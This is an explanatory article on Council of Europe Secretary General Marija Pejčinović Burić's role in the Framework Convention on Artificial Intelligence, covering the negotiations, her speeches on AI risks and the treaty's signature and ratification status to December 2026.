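# Marija Pejčinović Burić and the Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence

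## Who is Marija Pejčinović Burić, and what could her office do about AI?

Marija Pejčinović Burić, born in 1963, is a Croatian politician and diplomat who served as Secretary General of the Council of Europe from 18 September 2019 to 18 September 2024. The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 European states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. During her term, its member governments, the European Union and several non-European states negotiated the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It is called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, to which the full title adds "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law". The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

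How responsible she was for the treaty depends partly on what a Secretary General can do. The Secretary General has a good deal of influence over what the staff work on, but no vote on the governments' decisions.

### The organisation and its parts

Ten governments founded the Council of Europe in London on 5 May 1949, with its seat in Strasbourg. The Statute of the Council of Europe (1949) requires every member to accept the rule of law and the enjoyment of human rights by everyone within its jurisdiction. Article 1 excludes national defence from the organisation's scope, which still affects what its AI treaty can cover.

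The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union. *Multilateralism 2020* (2020), Pejčinović Burić's first annual report, points out that all EU countries belong to it. So do many others, including the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. (The European Council and the Council of the European Union are different bodies, and both are part of the EU.) The difference that matters for AI is that the EU can pass laws that apply directly to companies and public bodies, as it did in 2024 with the EU AI Act. The Council of Europe has no such power, so its governments agree on the text of a treaty and each state then decides whether to join. The best known of these treaties is the European Convention on Human Rights, under which people can take a state to the European Court of Human Rights.

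The Committee of Ministers makes the decisions. It consists of the foreign ministers of the member states or their deputies, and each state has one vote. It concludes treaties, makes recommendations to governments, adopts the budget and sets up expert committees. Under the Statute, a recommendation to governments needs all the votes cast, while most other decisions need two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all the members.

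The Parliamentary Assembly consists of members of national parliaments. It debates, sends recommendations to the Committee of Ministers and gives opinions on draft treaties, but it cannot make law. It also elects the Secretary General from candidates the Committee of Ministers proposes. The Secretary General runs the Secretariat, the permanent staff that serves both bodies.

### A career in European affairs

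Pejčinović Burić came to the job after two decades of work on European integration. According to the Council of Europe's *Biography of Marija Pejčinović Burić*, she studied economics in Zagreb and European studies at the College of Europe, and in 2000 became an assistant minister in Croatia's Ministry of European Integration. From 2006 to 2008 she was on the team that negotiated Croatia's entry into the EU and handled four chapters of the talks, including external relations and institutions. She then spent three years in parliament for the centre-right Croatian Democratic Union. She was foreign minister and deputy prime minister from June 2017 to July 2019.

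She also had experience within the Council of Europe. As a member of parliament, she had belonged to Croatia's delegation to the Parliamentary Assembly, for which she wrote a report on youth unemployment. She chaired the Committee of Ministers from May to November 2018, when it was Croatia's turn. Her CV includes no post in technology policy.

Four governments nominated candidates for Secretary General in 2019, and the Committee of Ministers sent two names to the Assembly: Marija Pejčinović Burić and Didier Reynders, Belgium's foreign minister. On 26 June the Assembly elected Pejčinović Burić by 159 votes to 105, according to Emerging Europe's *Croatian Marija Pejčinović Burić elected secretary general of the Council of Europe*. Agence Europe's *A number of challenges await Secretary General Marija Pejčinović Burić* reported that the result surprised everyone. In her first speech to the Assembly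 as Secretary General, on 2 October, she said she had no illusions that her term would be easy.

Within six months of Pejčinović Burić taking office, the pandemic had closed much of Europe. In April 2020 she sent all 47 member states a guide to keeping emergency measures within human rights law. In 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and the Council of Europe expelled it, leaving 46 members.

The expulsion shows why official accounts of her term need careful reading. The Council of Europe's *Marija Pejčinović Burić*, a tribute published for the organisation's 75th anniversary, says she condemned the invasion, "leading to Russia's expulsion from the Organisation". Under Article 8 of the Statute, only the Committee of Ministers can expel a member. Her condemnation may well have helped, but the member governments made the decision. The tribute goes from a 2023 summit held "under her leadership" to the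 AI treaty with just as little explanation.

### Priorities, money, staff and a public voice

According to the Council of Europe's official page, *Secretary General*, the holder leads and represents the organisation and is responsible for planning and directing its work programme and budget. Most of the office's influence comes from its role in the work programme and budget.

Each year the Secretary General submits a budget, and the Committee of Ministers adopts it. Pejčinović Burić had been in office about two months when the Committee adopted the programme and budget for 2020 and 2021, on her recommendation, as she wrote in the annual report. The ministers also accepted her proposal to move from "zero nominal growth" to "zero real growth", which meant the budget would rise with prices instead of staying at the same number of euros. That ended years of real cuts. The change provided no extra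 money in real terms for AI or anything else, but new committees need staff and meetings, which are hard to fund from a shrinking budget. The Secretary General must also give the Committee an estimate of the cost of carrying out each recommendation put before it. A resolution that needs extra money does not count as adopted until the Committee has also approved the estimate.

The Secretary General's proposals also shaped longer-term planning. In 2020 Pejčinović Burić announced a four-year strategy that she hoped the ministers would endorse the following May. Leblanc reports in *Parliamentary Assembly contributes to definition of Council of Europe's strategic priorities* that the Assembly responded with its own resolution, which listed AI among the challenges posed by new technologies. The ministers were then to start their discussion from her proposal.

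She appointed the staff, except for the Deputy Secretary General, whom the Assembly also elects. According to the Council of Europe's *Organisation and Mandates of the Secretariat*, her Private Office helped set each department's objectives and cleared Secretariat documents before their release. These powers mattered because government delegates come to Strasbourg for a few days at a time, while the staff prepare the papers and write up the meetings. The staff who did this work for the AI committees ultimately answered to her.

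A Secretary General's remaining power is to keep a subject publicly in front of ministers and parliamentarians. On 29 January 2020 Pejčinović Burić addressed the Parliamentary Assembly and took questions. According to a notice from the Council of Europe (2020), her priorities included populism and hate speech, discrimination against minority groups, attacks on journalists and their outlets and, last on the list, the misuse of new technologies, including AI. She wanted the organisation to take a leading role in meeting these challenges, and told the members, "As our societies change, and new challenges arise, we must be there". By July, when she presented the annual report to journalists, she was naming AI beside gender equality and the fight against hate speech and hate crimes, according to the notice for the Council of Europe's *Multilateralism 2020* (2020). Both notices are short summaries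 by the press office, so the order of the items may mean little, but they show that AI was on her public agenda from her first months.

AI was already on the organisation's agenda when she took office. Foreign ministers meeting in Helsinki four months earlier, in May 2019, had agreed on eight priorities, including AI. The annual report has a chapter on the follow-up to each, and she wrote there that carrying out the Helsinki decisions had been "a key priority" for her. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020) on the third session of CAHAI, the committee that first studied a legal framework for AI, gives 11 September 2019 as the date the Committee of Ministers adopted CAHAI's terms of reference. Her term began one week later.

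### Where the powers stop

The Statute gives votes to states, and the Secretary General does not represent one. On taking office, the Secretary General declares before the Committee of Ministers that he or she will take no instructions from any government. This protects the office from pressure, but it also means that the Secretary General has no country to speak for when governments bargain over a text. Article 37 makes the Secretary General responsible to the Committee of Ministers for the Secretariat's work, but no article gives the office power to negotiate a treaty, amend a draft or block one. To create a new convention, the Committee of Ministers sets up a committee, defines its task and approves the result.

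During the questions on 29 January, Frédéric Reiss, a French member of the Assembly, asked Pejčinović Burić how she meant to get states to carry out the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights more fully. She replied that supervising the judgments was a matter for the Committee of Ministers, which she intended to support, according to the report on the session in the French Assemblée nationale's *Travaux de la délégation française*. On AI, too, she could press the governments and give them staff and a budget proposal, but the decision was theirs.

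### Binding and non-binding texts

Governments can make two main kinds of decision. A convention is a treaty that binds the states that join it. A recommendation is advice from the Committee of Ministers to the member states. Under Article 15 of the Statute, the Committee may ask governments what they have done about a recommendation, but it cannot make them act.

A convention takes effect in stages. The Committee of Ministers first adopts the text, which at that point binds no one. A state then signs to record its intention to join, and later ratifies, usually after a vote in the national parliament, to formally consent to be bound. The treaty enters into force only when the number of parties it specifies have ratified it. Years can pass between signing and being bound, and some states that sign never ratify. A recommendation needs no signature or ratification and is complete on the day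 the Committee adopts it.

Some Council of Europe conventions are open to states outside Europe. In a keynote in Vilnius in June 2024, Pejčinović Burić cited the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and Convention 108 on data protection as examples, according to a machine transcript on EuroDIG Wiki's *Marija Pejčinović Burić* (2024). The AI treaty is also open to non-European states. She asked countries to sign it, ratify it and bring it into force, and said a general treaty would not be enough without further binding and non-binding instruments for particular sectors.

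### A non-binding text on algorithms

By then the organisation had had a non-binding text in this field for four years. On 8 April 2020 the Ministers' Deputies, who sit for the foreign ministers in the Committee of Ministers, adopted the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020), on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems. Its broad definition of these systems covers applications that gather, sort or classify data, draw inferences from it, make recommendations or take decisions, and so includes both spam filters and predictive policing tools. Heavier safeguards apply to "high risk" uses, where a decision can have serious consequences for someone, or where people have no real alternative to the system and an infringement of their rights is particularly likely.

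Suppose a welfare ministry wants to buy software that flags benefit claims as possible fraud. Under the guidelines for states, the ministry should assess the effects on human rights before it buys the software, and again during development and use. It should submit the assessment to independent experts and make it public, and the supplier's trade secrets should not prevent the assessment. Claimants should learn at the first contact that an algorithm plays a part in the decision. Anyone who contests the result should have the right to a hearing, a thorough review and the possibility of a decision that is not automated, and cannot waive that right. If the assessment finds a significant risk that the ministry cannot reduce, the ministry should not use the software.

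Companies have a separate chapter. Whatever their size, and whether or not their own state has legislated, they should:

- check their systems for harm to human rights and for discriminatory effects;
- tell the people affected when a system can have a significant impact on their rights;
- keep human reviewers within reach of anyone who wants to complain, and publish the number, type and outcome of complaints;
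- submit high-risk systems to regular review by independent experts;
- give independent researchers, journalists and civil society groups access to relevant data, within the limits of privacy law.

A user who refuses new terms of service should not lose basic services as a result.

Much of this is more specific than treaty language usually is. The attraction of a non-binding text is that governments can agree to detail they might resist in a convention, but little follows if they ignore it. Governments are to review their progress regularly and report on it within the Committee of Ministers, with no deadline and no penalty. The binding obligations behind the guidelines come mainly from the European Convention on Human Rights. The benefit claimant in the example could eventually complain to the Court in Strasbourg of an unfair hearing or a breach of privacy, but a complaint that the ministry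 had disregarded the Recommendation would not succeed by itself. The Court hears cases only against states, so a company's duties become enforceable when a national parliament writes them into law.

The text took the usual route through committees, starting with an expert group known as MSI-AUT, which wrote it. The group's final draft, the Council of Europe's *Addressing the impacts of Algorithms on Human Rights*, has a reference number from 2018, so the work had probably begun well before Pejčinović Burić's election. In August 2019 the digital rights group Access Now and the Wikimedia Foundation sent joint comments. The experts finished in the autumn, and on 5 November the draft went to the delegations on the steering committee for media and information society, according to the Council of Europe's *Opinion on the Draft Recommendation on the Human Rights Impact* (2019), which the committee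 for Convention 108 issued. Government representatives on the steering committee could then propose changes and new wording directly to the Committee of Ministers, as Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* explained while urging them to adopt the strongest text they could. After the adoption, ECNL, a civil society organisation that had also sent suggestions, saw some of them in the final version but would have liked a more explicit duty on states to consult human rights groups.

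Pejčinović Burić had been in office for almost seven months when the Deputies adopted the Recommendation, and the record shows no personal involvement by her. The official announcement, the Council of Europe's *Algorithms and automation* (2020), contains no statement from her. Two months later, in her introduction to the annual report, she wrote of an "urgent need to further explore the impact of artificial intelligence" on European standards but did not mention the Recommendation.

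## How was the AI treaty made, what was her part in it, and where does it stand?

Member governments began to consider a binding text while experts were still finishing the Recommendation on algorithms. The Committee of Ministers adopted the terms of reference for the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) a week before Pejčinović Burić took office, so she inherited the decision to look into a treaty. Nearly all the work that followed took place during her term, and the signing ceremony was held thirteen days before she left office.

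### CAHAI studies the question, 2019–2021

CAHAI consisted of government representatives, with other states, international organisations, companies and civil society groups taking part as observers. It had to work out whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. It first met in Strasbourg from 18 to 20 November 2019.

Gabriella Battaini-Dragoni, the Deputy Secretary General, gave the opening speech, published as the Council of Europe's *Opening of the 1st meeting of the Ad Hoc Committee*. She told the delegates that the world had nearly two hundred ethical charters on AI, up from four or five in 2006, but that these were a form of self-regulation that could not deal with every problem. CAHAI was to say what a binding framework might look like "if we choose to follow that path". She asked whether there should be a framework convention and how anyone would check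 that states kept to it, and left both questions to the committee.

According to the Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019), two senior staff members chaired the meeting until the delegates elected Gregor Strojin of Slovenia. The delegates also elected a bureau, the small group that steers a committee between meetings, which included Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, who would later chair the treaty negotiations. Delegations wanted the feasibility study to list the existing laws and guidelines that applied to AI, along with the technology's risks and opportunities. They had not settled on a treaty and thought the most suitable kind of legal framework needed further consideration. CAHAI then told the bureau to prepare the lists with help from Pejčinović Burić's staff.

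The same report contains the earliest trace of her own involvement. The French ambassador promised her presence in an invitation to a reception on the second day, and at the close of the meeting Strojin thanked her for her "strong support" for CAHAI's work. Such thanks are routine, and her own staff wrote the report. Strojin also thanked France, which had been chairing the Committee of Ministers, for supporting both CAHAI's establishment and its work, but he credited Pejčinović Burić only with supporting the work, which fits the dates.

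In its feasibility study, adopted in December 2020, CAHAI found that no international treaty dealt specifically with AI and that existing human rights law applied to AI but left gaps in protection. It recommended a combination of binding and non-binding texts. A year later, at the end of its mandate, CAHAI sent the Committee of Ministers its final proposals for a general convention covering AI across all sectors, to which governments could add more detailed texts for particular fields. The negotiators started from this outline.

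### The CAI negotiates the text, 2022–2024

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) replaced CAHAI in 2022 and held its first meeting in Rome on 4 April. Once again a deputy opened it, this time Bjørn Berge, Battaini-Dragoni's successor. In his speech, *Opening of the First Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Berge said he believed the member states wanted "to regulate as much as necessary, not as much as possible". The line is a useful summary of the organisation's approach, but it is Berge's, not Pejčinović Burić's.

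The speech also shows that the staff could settle little by themselves. Foreign ministers were due to decide in Turin on 20 May what the work should lead to. "Hopefully a new convention, but this we need a decision on," Berge told the committee. The governments chose a convention. The CAI's mandate was to negotiate a final text by the autumn of 2023, and its members elected Schneider as chair.

Russia no longer took part, because the Council of Europe had expelled it less than three weeks before the CAI met. At CAHAI's first meeting, an official from Russia's economics ministry and a manager from the state-controlled bank Sberbank had presented the country's approach to AI. Eleven states from outside the organisation eventually took part: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The European Union also negotiated,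 alongside its own member states.

Wade Hoxtell studied the talks for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin. In GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), Hoxtell reports that the European Commission, which spoke for the EU, and the United States dominated the discussions. The negotiators made their main compromises over private companies and national security. Hoxtell expects these compromises to weaken the treaty's effect but make it easier for more states to join.

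The chair and the staff did much of the drafting between meetings. The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) shows how this worked. After delegations had gone through all of an earlier version, the "revised Zero Draft", once, Schneider produced a new document with the Secretariat's assistance. It combined provisions the delegations had provisionally accepted with new proposals of his own, marked as such, and became the basis for the next round. Drafting proposals gave Schneider and the Secretariat some influence over the outcome, and the Secretariat staff worked for Pejčinović Burić. This was her office's closest involvement in the wording of the treaty. The document attributes its proposals to the chair, and delegations remained free to reject them.

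Two months before that draft, the project had received its highest political backing. Heads of state and government met in Reykjavik on 16 and 17 May 2023 for the Council of Europe's fourth summit, the first since 2005. Their declaration committed them to finishing the AI convention as a priority. Negotiations had been going on for a year and the leaders added no provisions, but the summit mattered because presidents and prime ministers had now told their own delegations to finish. Speaking in Slovenia the following February, Pejčinović Burić (2024), in *Opening ceremony of the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, fairly said that European leaders had "endorsed our approach" in Reykjavik.

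Pejčinović Burić's most visible contribution during the talks was recruiting countries to join them. In September 2023 she told ministers at a United Nations meeting that the treaty, though drafted in Europe, could have a global reach, and invited their countries to take part. The non-European participants she named were Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See, the United States and Israel. By the time of her speech in Slovenia, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay had joined the list. Some or all of these five were probably already seeking to join before her appeal, since she also told the ministers that several countries outside Europe had applied for observer status.

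### Did her timetable hold?

In the September speech, she gave mid-March 2024 as the target for a finished text. The CAI met that target, which was about half a year later than the one in its original mandate. She said in a statement that the committee had reached final agreement the previous day. Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor disappointed with Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* dates her statement to Friday 15 March, which puts the agreement on 14 March. *Text of first legally binding global instrument to address risks* (2024), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), dates the agreement to 15 March.

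Her other forecast, made in February 2024, was less accurate. She expected the convention to open for signature "this Spring", but the procedure left little time for that. According to the EEAS notice, the Committee of Ministers sent the draft to the Parliamentary Assembly for an opinion on 20 March and planned to decide at its annual session on 17 May. The ministers kept to that date, but the convention did not open for signature until 5 September, when justice ministers met in Vilnius. Lithuania was by then chairing the Committee of Ministers. The delay did no obvious harm, and she did not control the Assembly's calendar or the choice of ceremony.

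### Her statements of March and May 2024

Pejčinović Burić was most enthusiastic in her March statement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Framework Convention*, she called the finished text "an extraordinary achievement". She said it "strikes the right regulatory balance" because governments, experts, industry and civil society had all contributed, and predicted that once adopted it would "bring everyone together in appreciation of its impact".

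That prediction was immediately in doubt. Agence Europe quoted her statement in an article and reported in the headline that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, was disappointed with the treaty.

Her account of how the negotiators reached their balance also needs qualifying. According to the Council of Europe's web page on the treaty, 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry took part in its development and could comment on drafts, which is a lot of outside participants for an intergovernmental treaty. But GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2026), a shorter paper by Hoxtell, reports that the state negotiators kept them out of the final drafting group. They were therefore absent when the governments made their final compromises, and it is hard to say how much of the "right regulatory balance" came from them. China, India and most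 of the Global South were absent throughout.

The foreign ministers adopted the convention in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024. States that join take on general duties. They must have AI systems assessed for risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and take steps to reduce those risks. People whose rights a system violates must have access to a remedy, and people dealing with a machine must be told that they are. Governments must also consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium. A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the states and organisations that have joined, is to review how they carry out these duties.

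In the Council of Europe's announcement that day, Pejčinović Burić called the convention a global treaty, the first of its kind, and said that it "will ensure that Artificial Intelligence upholds people's rights". It was too early to say "will ensure", since the text did not yet bind anyone. She also said that the convention answered a need for a legal standard supported by states on different continents that shared the same values. Leblanc, in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI*, emphasized this second point and observed that the wish for the widest possible acceptance had already guided the drafting.

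A month later, in Vilnius for an internet governance conference, Pejčinović Burić credited the Committee on Artificial Intelligence with "bringing this text together" (*EuroDIG 2024*, 2024).

### Vilnius, 5 September 2024

The treaty had ten signatories on the first day. Seven were Council of Europe member states: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino and the United Kingdom. The other three were Israel, the United States and the European Union. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, represented the EU at the ceremony, according to EEAS's *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention* (2024).

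The Council of Europe's *Speeches 2024* (2024) shows that Pejčinović Burić spoke twice in Vilnius that day, at the signing and at the justice ministers' conference on accountability for crimes committed in Ukraine. In the Council of Europe's statement announcing the signing, she said that as AI spread, it had to uphold the organisation's standards and not weaken them, and that the convention was "designed to ensure just that". This is more careful than her wording in March and May, since drafters control a treaty's design but not its effect. She again called the text "strong and balanced" and praised the "open and inclusive approach" behind it. She hoped that these would be "the first of many signatures" and that ratifications would follow quickly.

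She gave her farewell statement to the Ministers' Deputies twelve days later. Alain Berset, a former president of Switzerland, succeeded her, so she has had no part in what has happened to the treaty since then.

### Signatures and ratifications up to December 2026

Before the treaty can take effect, at least five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed from the date this condition is met. If the condition were met on 10 January, for example, the three months would end on 10 April and the treaty would start to bind its parties on 1 May.

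Eleven more signatories have followed the original ten. Canada and Japan signed in Paris on 11 February 2025, around the AI Action Summit that France was hosting. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a government register, lists them all:

| Date of signature | Member states of the Council of Europe | Others |
|---|---|---|
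| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | European Union, Israel, United States |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | |
| 11 February 2025 | | Canada, Japan |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | |
| 2 September 2025 | | Uruguay |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | |
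| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | |

France, Germany, Italy and the other EU countries have not signed separately because the EU signed as a single party. Of the 19 Council of Europe member states outside the EU, 15 have signed, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey. Support in Europe is therefore broader than a count of 15 out of 46 suggests. Eleven non-member states helped to negotiate the text, and five of them have signed. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not.

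Ratification has gone much more slowly than Pejčinović Burić hoped. The EU was the first to ratify, and it took 20 months. The European Commission's proposal to join, *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), reached the EU's governments in June 2025. The European Parliament then consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU completed the ratification on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, Moldova, during the foreign ministers' annual session.

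Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified the treaty on 28 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), a monthly list kept by its treaty office. It was the first member state to do so, less than eleven months after signing. None of the seven member states that signed in Vilnius has ratified it yet. The November list shows no further change.

At the beginning of December 2026 the treaty has 21 signatories and two ratifications, and is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council. The treaty therefore needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states. Unless EU countries join individually, those two will have to come from the 18 remaining member states outside the EU. Even if all three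 ratifications arrived before the end of December, the treaty could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

According to the official registers, no state had ratified the treaty in August 2025. The United Kingdom and Norway had only signed it, and France had not signed. Some web pages are wrong about this. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) has an update dated August 2025 announcing that the treaty had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The update lists all three countries among the states that had ratified.

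The United States signed the treaty under President Biden but, like the United Kingdom and Norway, has not ratified it, and it is less likely than they are to do so. GPPi considers ratification "highly unlikely" under President Trump and warns that other governments may follow the American example. The treaty can enter into force without the United States, which could supply only one of the three ratifications still missing. But American negotiators helped shape the compromises in the text, and one argument for those compromises was that they would bring in countries like the United States.

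The delay also holds up the treaty's global reach and its supervision, both of which Pejčinović Burić had promised or hoped for. In March 2024 she said that countries all over the world would be eligible to join after the treaty's adoption. At present, only the EU and the states that took part in the negotiations can sign. Others become eligible once the treaty is in force, as the Council of Europe's notice on Canada and Japan (2025) indicates. The Conference of the Parties, which will supervise the treaty, cannot start work until then, and its members will have to decide how closely to check on one another. GPPi points out that the earliest parties will have the most say in those rules. For now, those parties are the European Union and Bosnia and Herzegovina.

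## What did she say AI endangers, and how did she want it governed?

Pejčinović Burić spoke about AI throughout her term, mostly in short speeches to ministers, diplomats and experts. Her staff probably drafted many of them. The printed text of her March 2023 lecture in Riga is marked "SG approved", with a time two days before she delivered it. The speeches are therefore good evidence of her public positions, but weaker evidence of what she thought privately.

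### The dangers and the benefits

She first spoke about AI as Secretary General on 20 September 2019, her second full day in the job. She was addressing ambassadors, experts and staff at a round table in Strasbourg on AI and democracy. According to the Council of Europe's *Round Table on Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Democracy* (2019), she warned that biased algorithms could discriminate by gender, race or sexual orientation, and that datasets with too few people from minority groups could increase inequality. A system trained on few examples of a group tends to make more mistakes about its members.

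Pejčinović Burić raised discrimination in most of her later speeches. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a public statement of 7 March 2024 ahead of International Women's Day, she pointed out that AI was affecting people's job prospects, health care and access to benefits. Without deliberate effort, she said, it "can and will become a force that entrenches, perpetuates and amplifies inequality". She wanted developers to assess a system's effects on human rights throughout its life, and she wanted more women in science and engineering. The assessments are probably more important, because a more diverse team may notice a problem sooner but still needs better data or tests to correct it.

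Her second main worry was what AI does to public information. At the World Forum for Democracy in Strasbourg in November 2019, she was fairly optimistic. She said democracy could withstand the internet if institutions were solid and transparent and citizens took part, according to AgenSIR's *World Forum for Democracy*. In June 2021, during the pandemic, she sounded more worried. In *Time to act*, Pejčinović Burić (2021) said that people were reading machine-written news and using automatically moderated platforms without realising it, and could not be sure which sources were authentic. She wanted citizens to understand this and journalists to be able to work freely. Her audience was the ministers responsible for media and the information society, who met online on 10 and 11 June, according to the Council of Europe's *Tackling AI’s impact on freedom of expression* (2021). The Association of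 European Journalists, which published the statement, wrongly described them as culture ministers.

Pejčinović Burić spoke more about elections from 2023. In *Europe at a crossroads*, on 17 March that year, she asked students at the Riga Graduate School of Law how Europe could prevent attacks on election campaigns and systems, or decide who was legally responsible for them (Pejčinović Burić, 2023). At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England that November, she warned governments and companies about deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) in political campaigns. On 5 February 2024, she told the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI at Brdo pri Kranju, Slovenia, that AI was already harming the technology and organisation behind election campaigns, sometimes through deliberate attacks. She named no country or incident, so the claim is hard to check.

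At Brdo she also said that bias and mistakes in AI could endanger the right to a fair trial. In a recorded message to a conference in Slovenia in July 2021, she had warned of two dangers she seldom mentioned elsewhere: mass surveillance through biometric identification, and profiling that determines which news and job advertisements people see.

She said less about employment. In Riga she asked, "What happens when low-skilled jobs are replaced by machines?" but did not answer. At Brdo, eleven months later, she counted relief from "tedious, repetitive or dangerous work" among AI's benefits. The two remarks are compatible, since a machine that relieves some workers of unpleasant tasks may also put others out of work. None of the tools she listed at Brdo was about employment.

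The other benefits she named at Brdo were better diagnosis and treatment of illness, more predictable law and more consistent court decisions. In her Women's Day statement, she added that AI could help identify bias. She did not ask governments to slow the technology down.

### Her case for a treaty

The July 2021 message contains her fullest argument for binding rules. She recorded it for a virtual conference held by Slovenia's justice ministry, mainly about the EU's proposed AI Act. The other opening speakers included three justice ministers and Didier Reynders, by then the European commissioner for justice, whom she had defeated for the post of Secretary General two years earlier, according to the Slovenian Ministry of Justice's *At the virtual conference held by the Ministry of Justice* (2021).

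She began with existing law. In the message (Council of Europe, *Conference on the Importance of the Ethical and Human Rights Aspects*), she said that every member state had ratified the European Convention on Human Rights and that it applied to every aspect of life, so AI had to comply with it. She later told the students in Riga that the Convention was a "living instrument". The European Court of Human Rights uses this phrase to mean that it interprets the 1950 text in the light of present conditions. In September 2023, Pejčinović Burić told ministers at a UN meeting that the AI treaty would build on existing standards.

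But if the rights already apply, it is not clear why governments need another treaty. In 2021 she answered that the many ethical principles for AI had no common basis and that nobody supervised them. That is a reason to want more than voluntary ethics, but it does not show that the European Convention is inadequate.

The Riga lecture contains a better reason, although she did not present it as one. The Council of Europe had often written separate treaties applying the European Convention's principles to particular problems, such as torture, organ trafficking and personal data. A separate treaty can set governments' obligations in advance, whereas the Court usually rules after someone has suffered harm. It can also bind countries outside the Convention, such as Canada and Japan. Her point about supervision is harder to defend while the AI treaty is not in force.

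Pejčinović Burić also argued that AI crosses borders. At Brdo she called for "cross-border solutions to cross-border problems", and in 2021 she had noted that companies often patented the technology abroad. This is a good reason to seek members outside Europe. However, she invited countries that shared the organisation's "aims and values", and a government that sponsors attacks on other countries' elections is unlikely to be among them. The treaty could help its parties act consistently against such attacks at home, but it could not bind a government that had not joined.

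Pejčinović Burić made the other two arguments on 19 June 2024 at the EuroDIG conference in Vilnius, where she described the treaty's principles as "technology neutral and therefore future-proof". A technology-neutral rule states what to protect without naming a particular kind of system. For example, a duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine covers both automated telephone lines and chatbots, and would cover whatever replaces them. Such rules last longer but leave more to interpretation, so two governments can both claim to follow the same principle while doing quite different things.

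She also argued that it was wrong to weigh innovation and regulation against each other, and that they should "move in tandem". This is a reasonable general aim, since people are more willing to use systems they have grounds to trust, but regulation sometimes does hold technology back. The organisation's own 2020 Recommendation on algorithms advises governments not to use a system if they cannot reduce a significant risk. Pejčinović Burić's language was also inconsistent, since in March she had praised the "right regulatory balance" of the finished treaty, and a balance implies that the two can conflict.

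### Do the two earlier treaties support her?

In Vilnius she offered two precedents, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and Convention 108 on data protection. The Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in 2001, requires states to criminalize acts such as breaking into a computer system, to give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and to help one another's investigations. She called it the "international gold standard". Convention 108 dates from 1981 and requires states to protect people when governments or companies process their personal data.

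Earlier Council of Europe treaties support her most basic point, that countries outside Europe will join. The United States and Japan are parties to the Budapest Convention, and Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay are parties to Convention 108. Both treaties also took years to enter into force, which makes the AI treaty's slow start look less alarming. The Budapest Convention took two years and seven months, with the same threshold as the AI treaty of five ratifications, three of them from member states. Convention 108 took more than four and a half years. The AI treaty has been open for signature for two years and three months.

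The conventions took even longer to spread beyond Europe. The United States helped negotiate the Budapest Convention but did not ratify it until 2006. Convention 108 gained its first party outside Europe, Uruguay, in 2013, after 32 years, and the United States has never joined it. China, India and Russia have not joined the Budapest Convention. Russia promoted a rival treaty at the United Nations, and the General Assembly adopted a UN cybercrime convention in December 2024. The Budapest Convention did not become the world's common law on cybercrime, though it may well be the gold standard among its parties.

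The precedents give less support to her claim that neutral principles are future-proof. In the same speech, she said that recent "upgrades" had kept both treaties in step with technology. Governments opened an amending protocol to Convention 108 for signature in 2018 and a second additional protocol to the Budapest Convention in 2022, and neither was in force when she spoke. The original treaties kept working in the meantime, so their general wording did prove durable. But she had said that the AI treaty's principles would ensure that gaps "are closed - and remain closed", and the history of the other two treaties suggests that governments will have to update it.

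Countries also gain less from one another by joining the AI treaty, which sets general duties, than by joining the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. A state that ratifies the Budapest Convention can call on foreign police for evidence, and this works best when all the countries involved punish the same acts. The success of the cybercrime treaty is therefore only modest evidence that the AI treaty will bring national rules closer together, as she hoped.

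### Elections, courts and other sectors

Pejčinović Burić never presented the treaty as sufficient. In 2021 she supported a "mixed approach" of one binding text with common principles and further texts, binding or not, for particular sectors. CAHAI had recommended a similar combination the previous December, and the foreign ministers had endorsed it in Hamburg before she recorded her message. In February 2024 she discussed AI with Slovenia's president in Ljubljana, according to STA's *CoE head Pejčinović Burić hails importance of AI convention at Brdo forum* (2024). In her speech at Brdo during the same visit, she described two of the existing sector texts in some detail.

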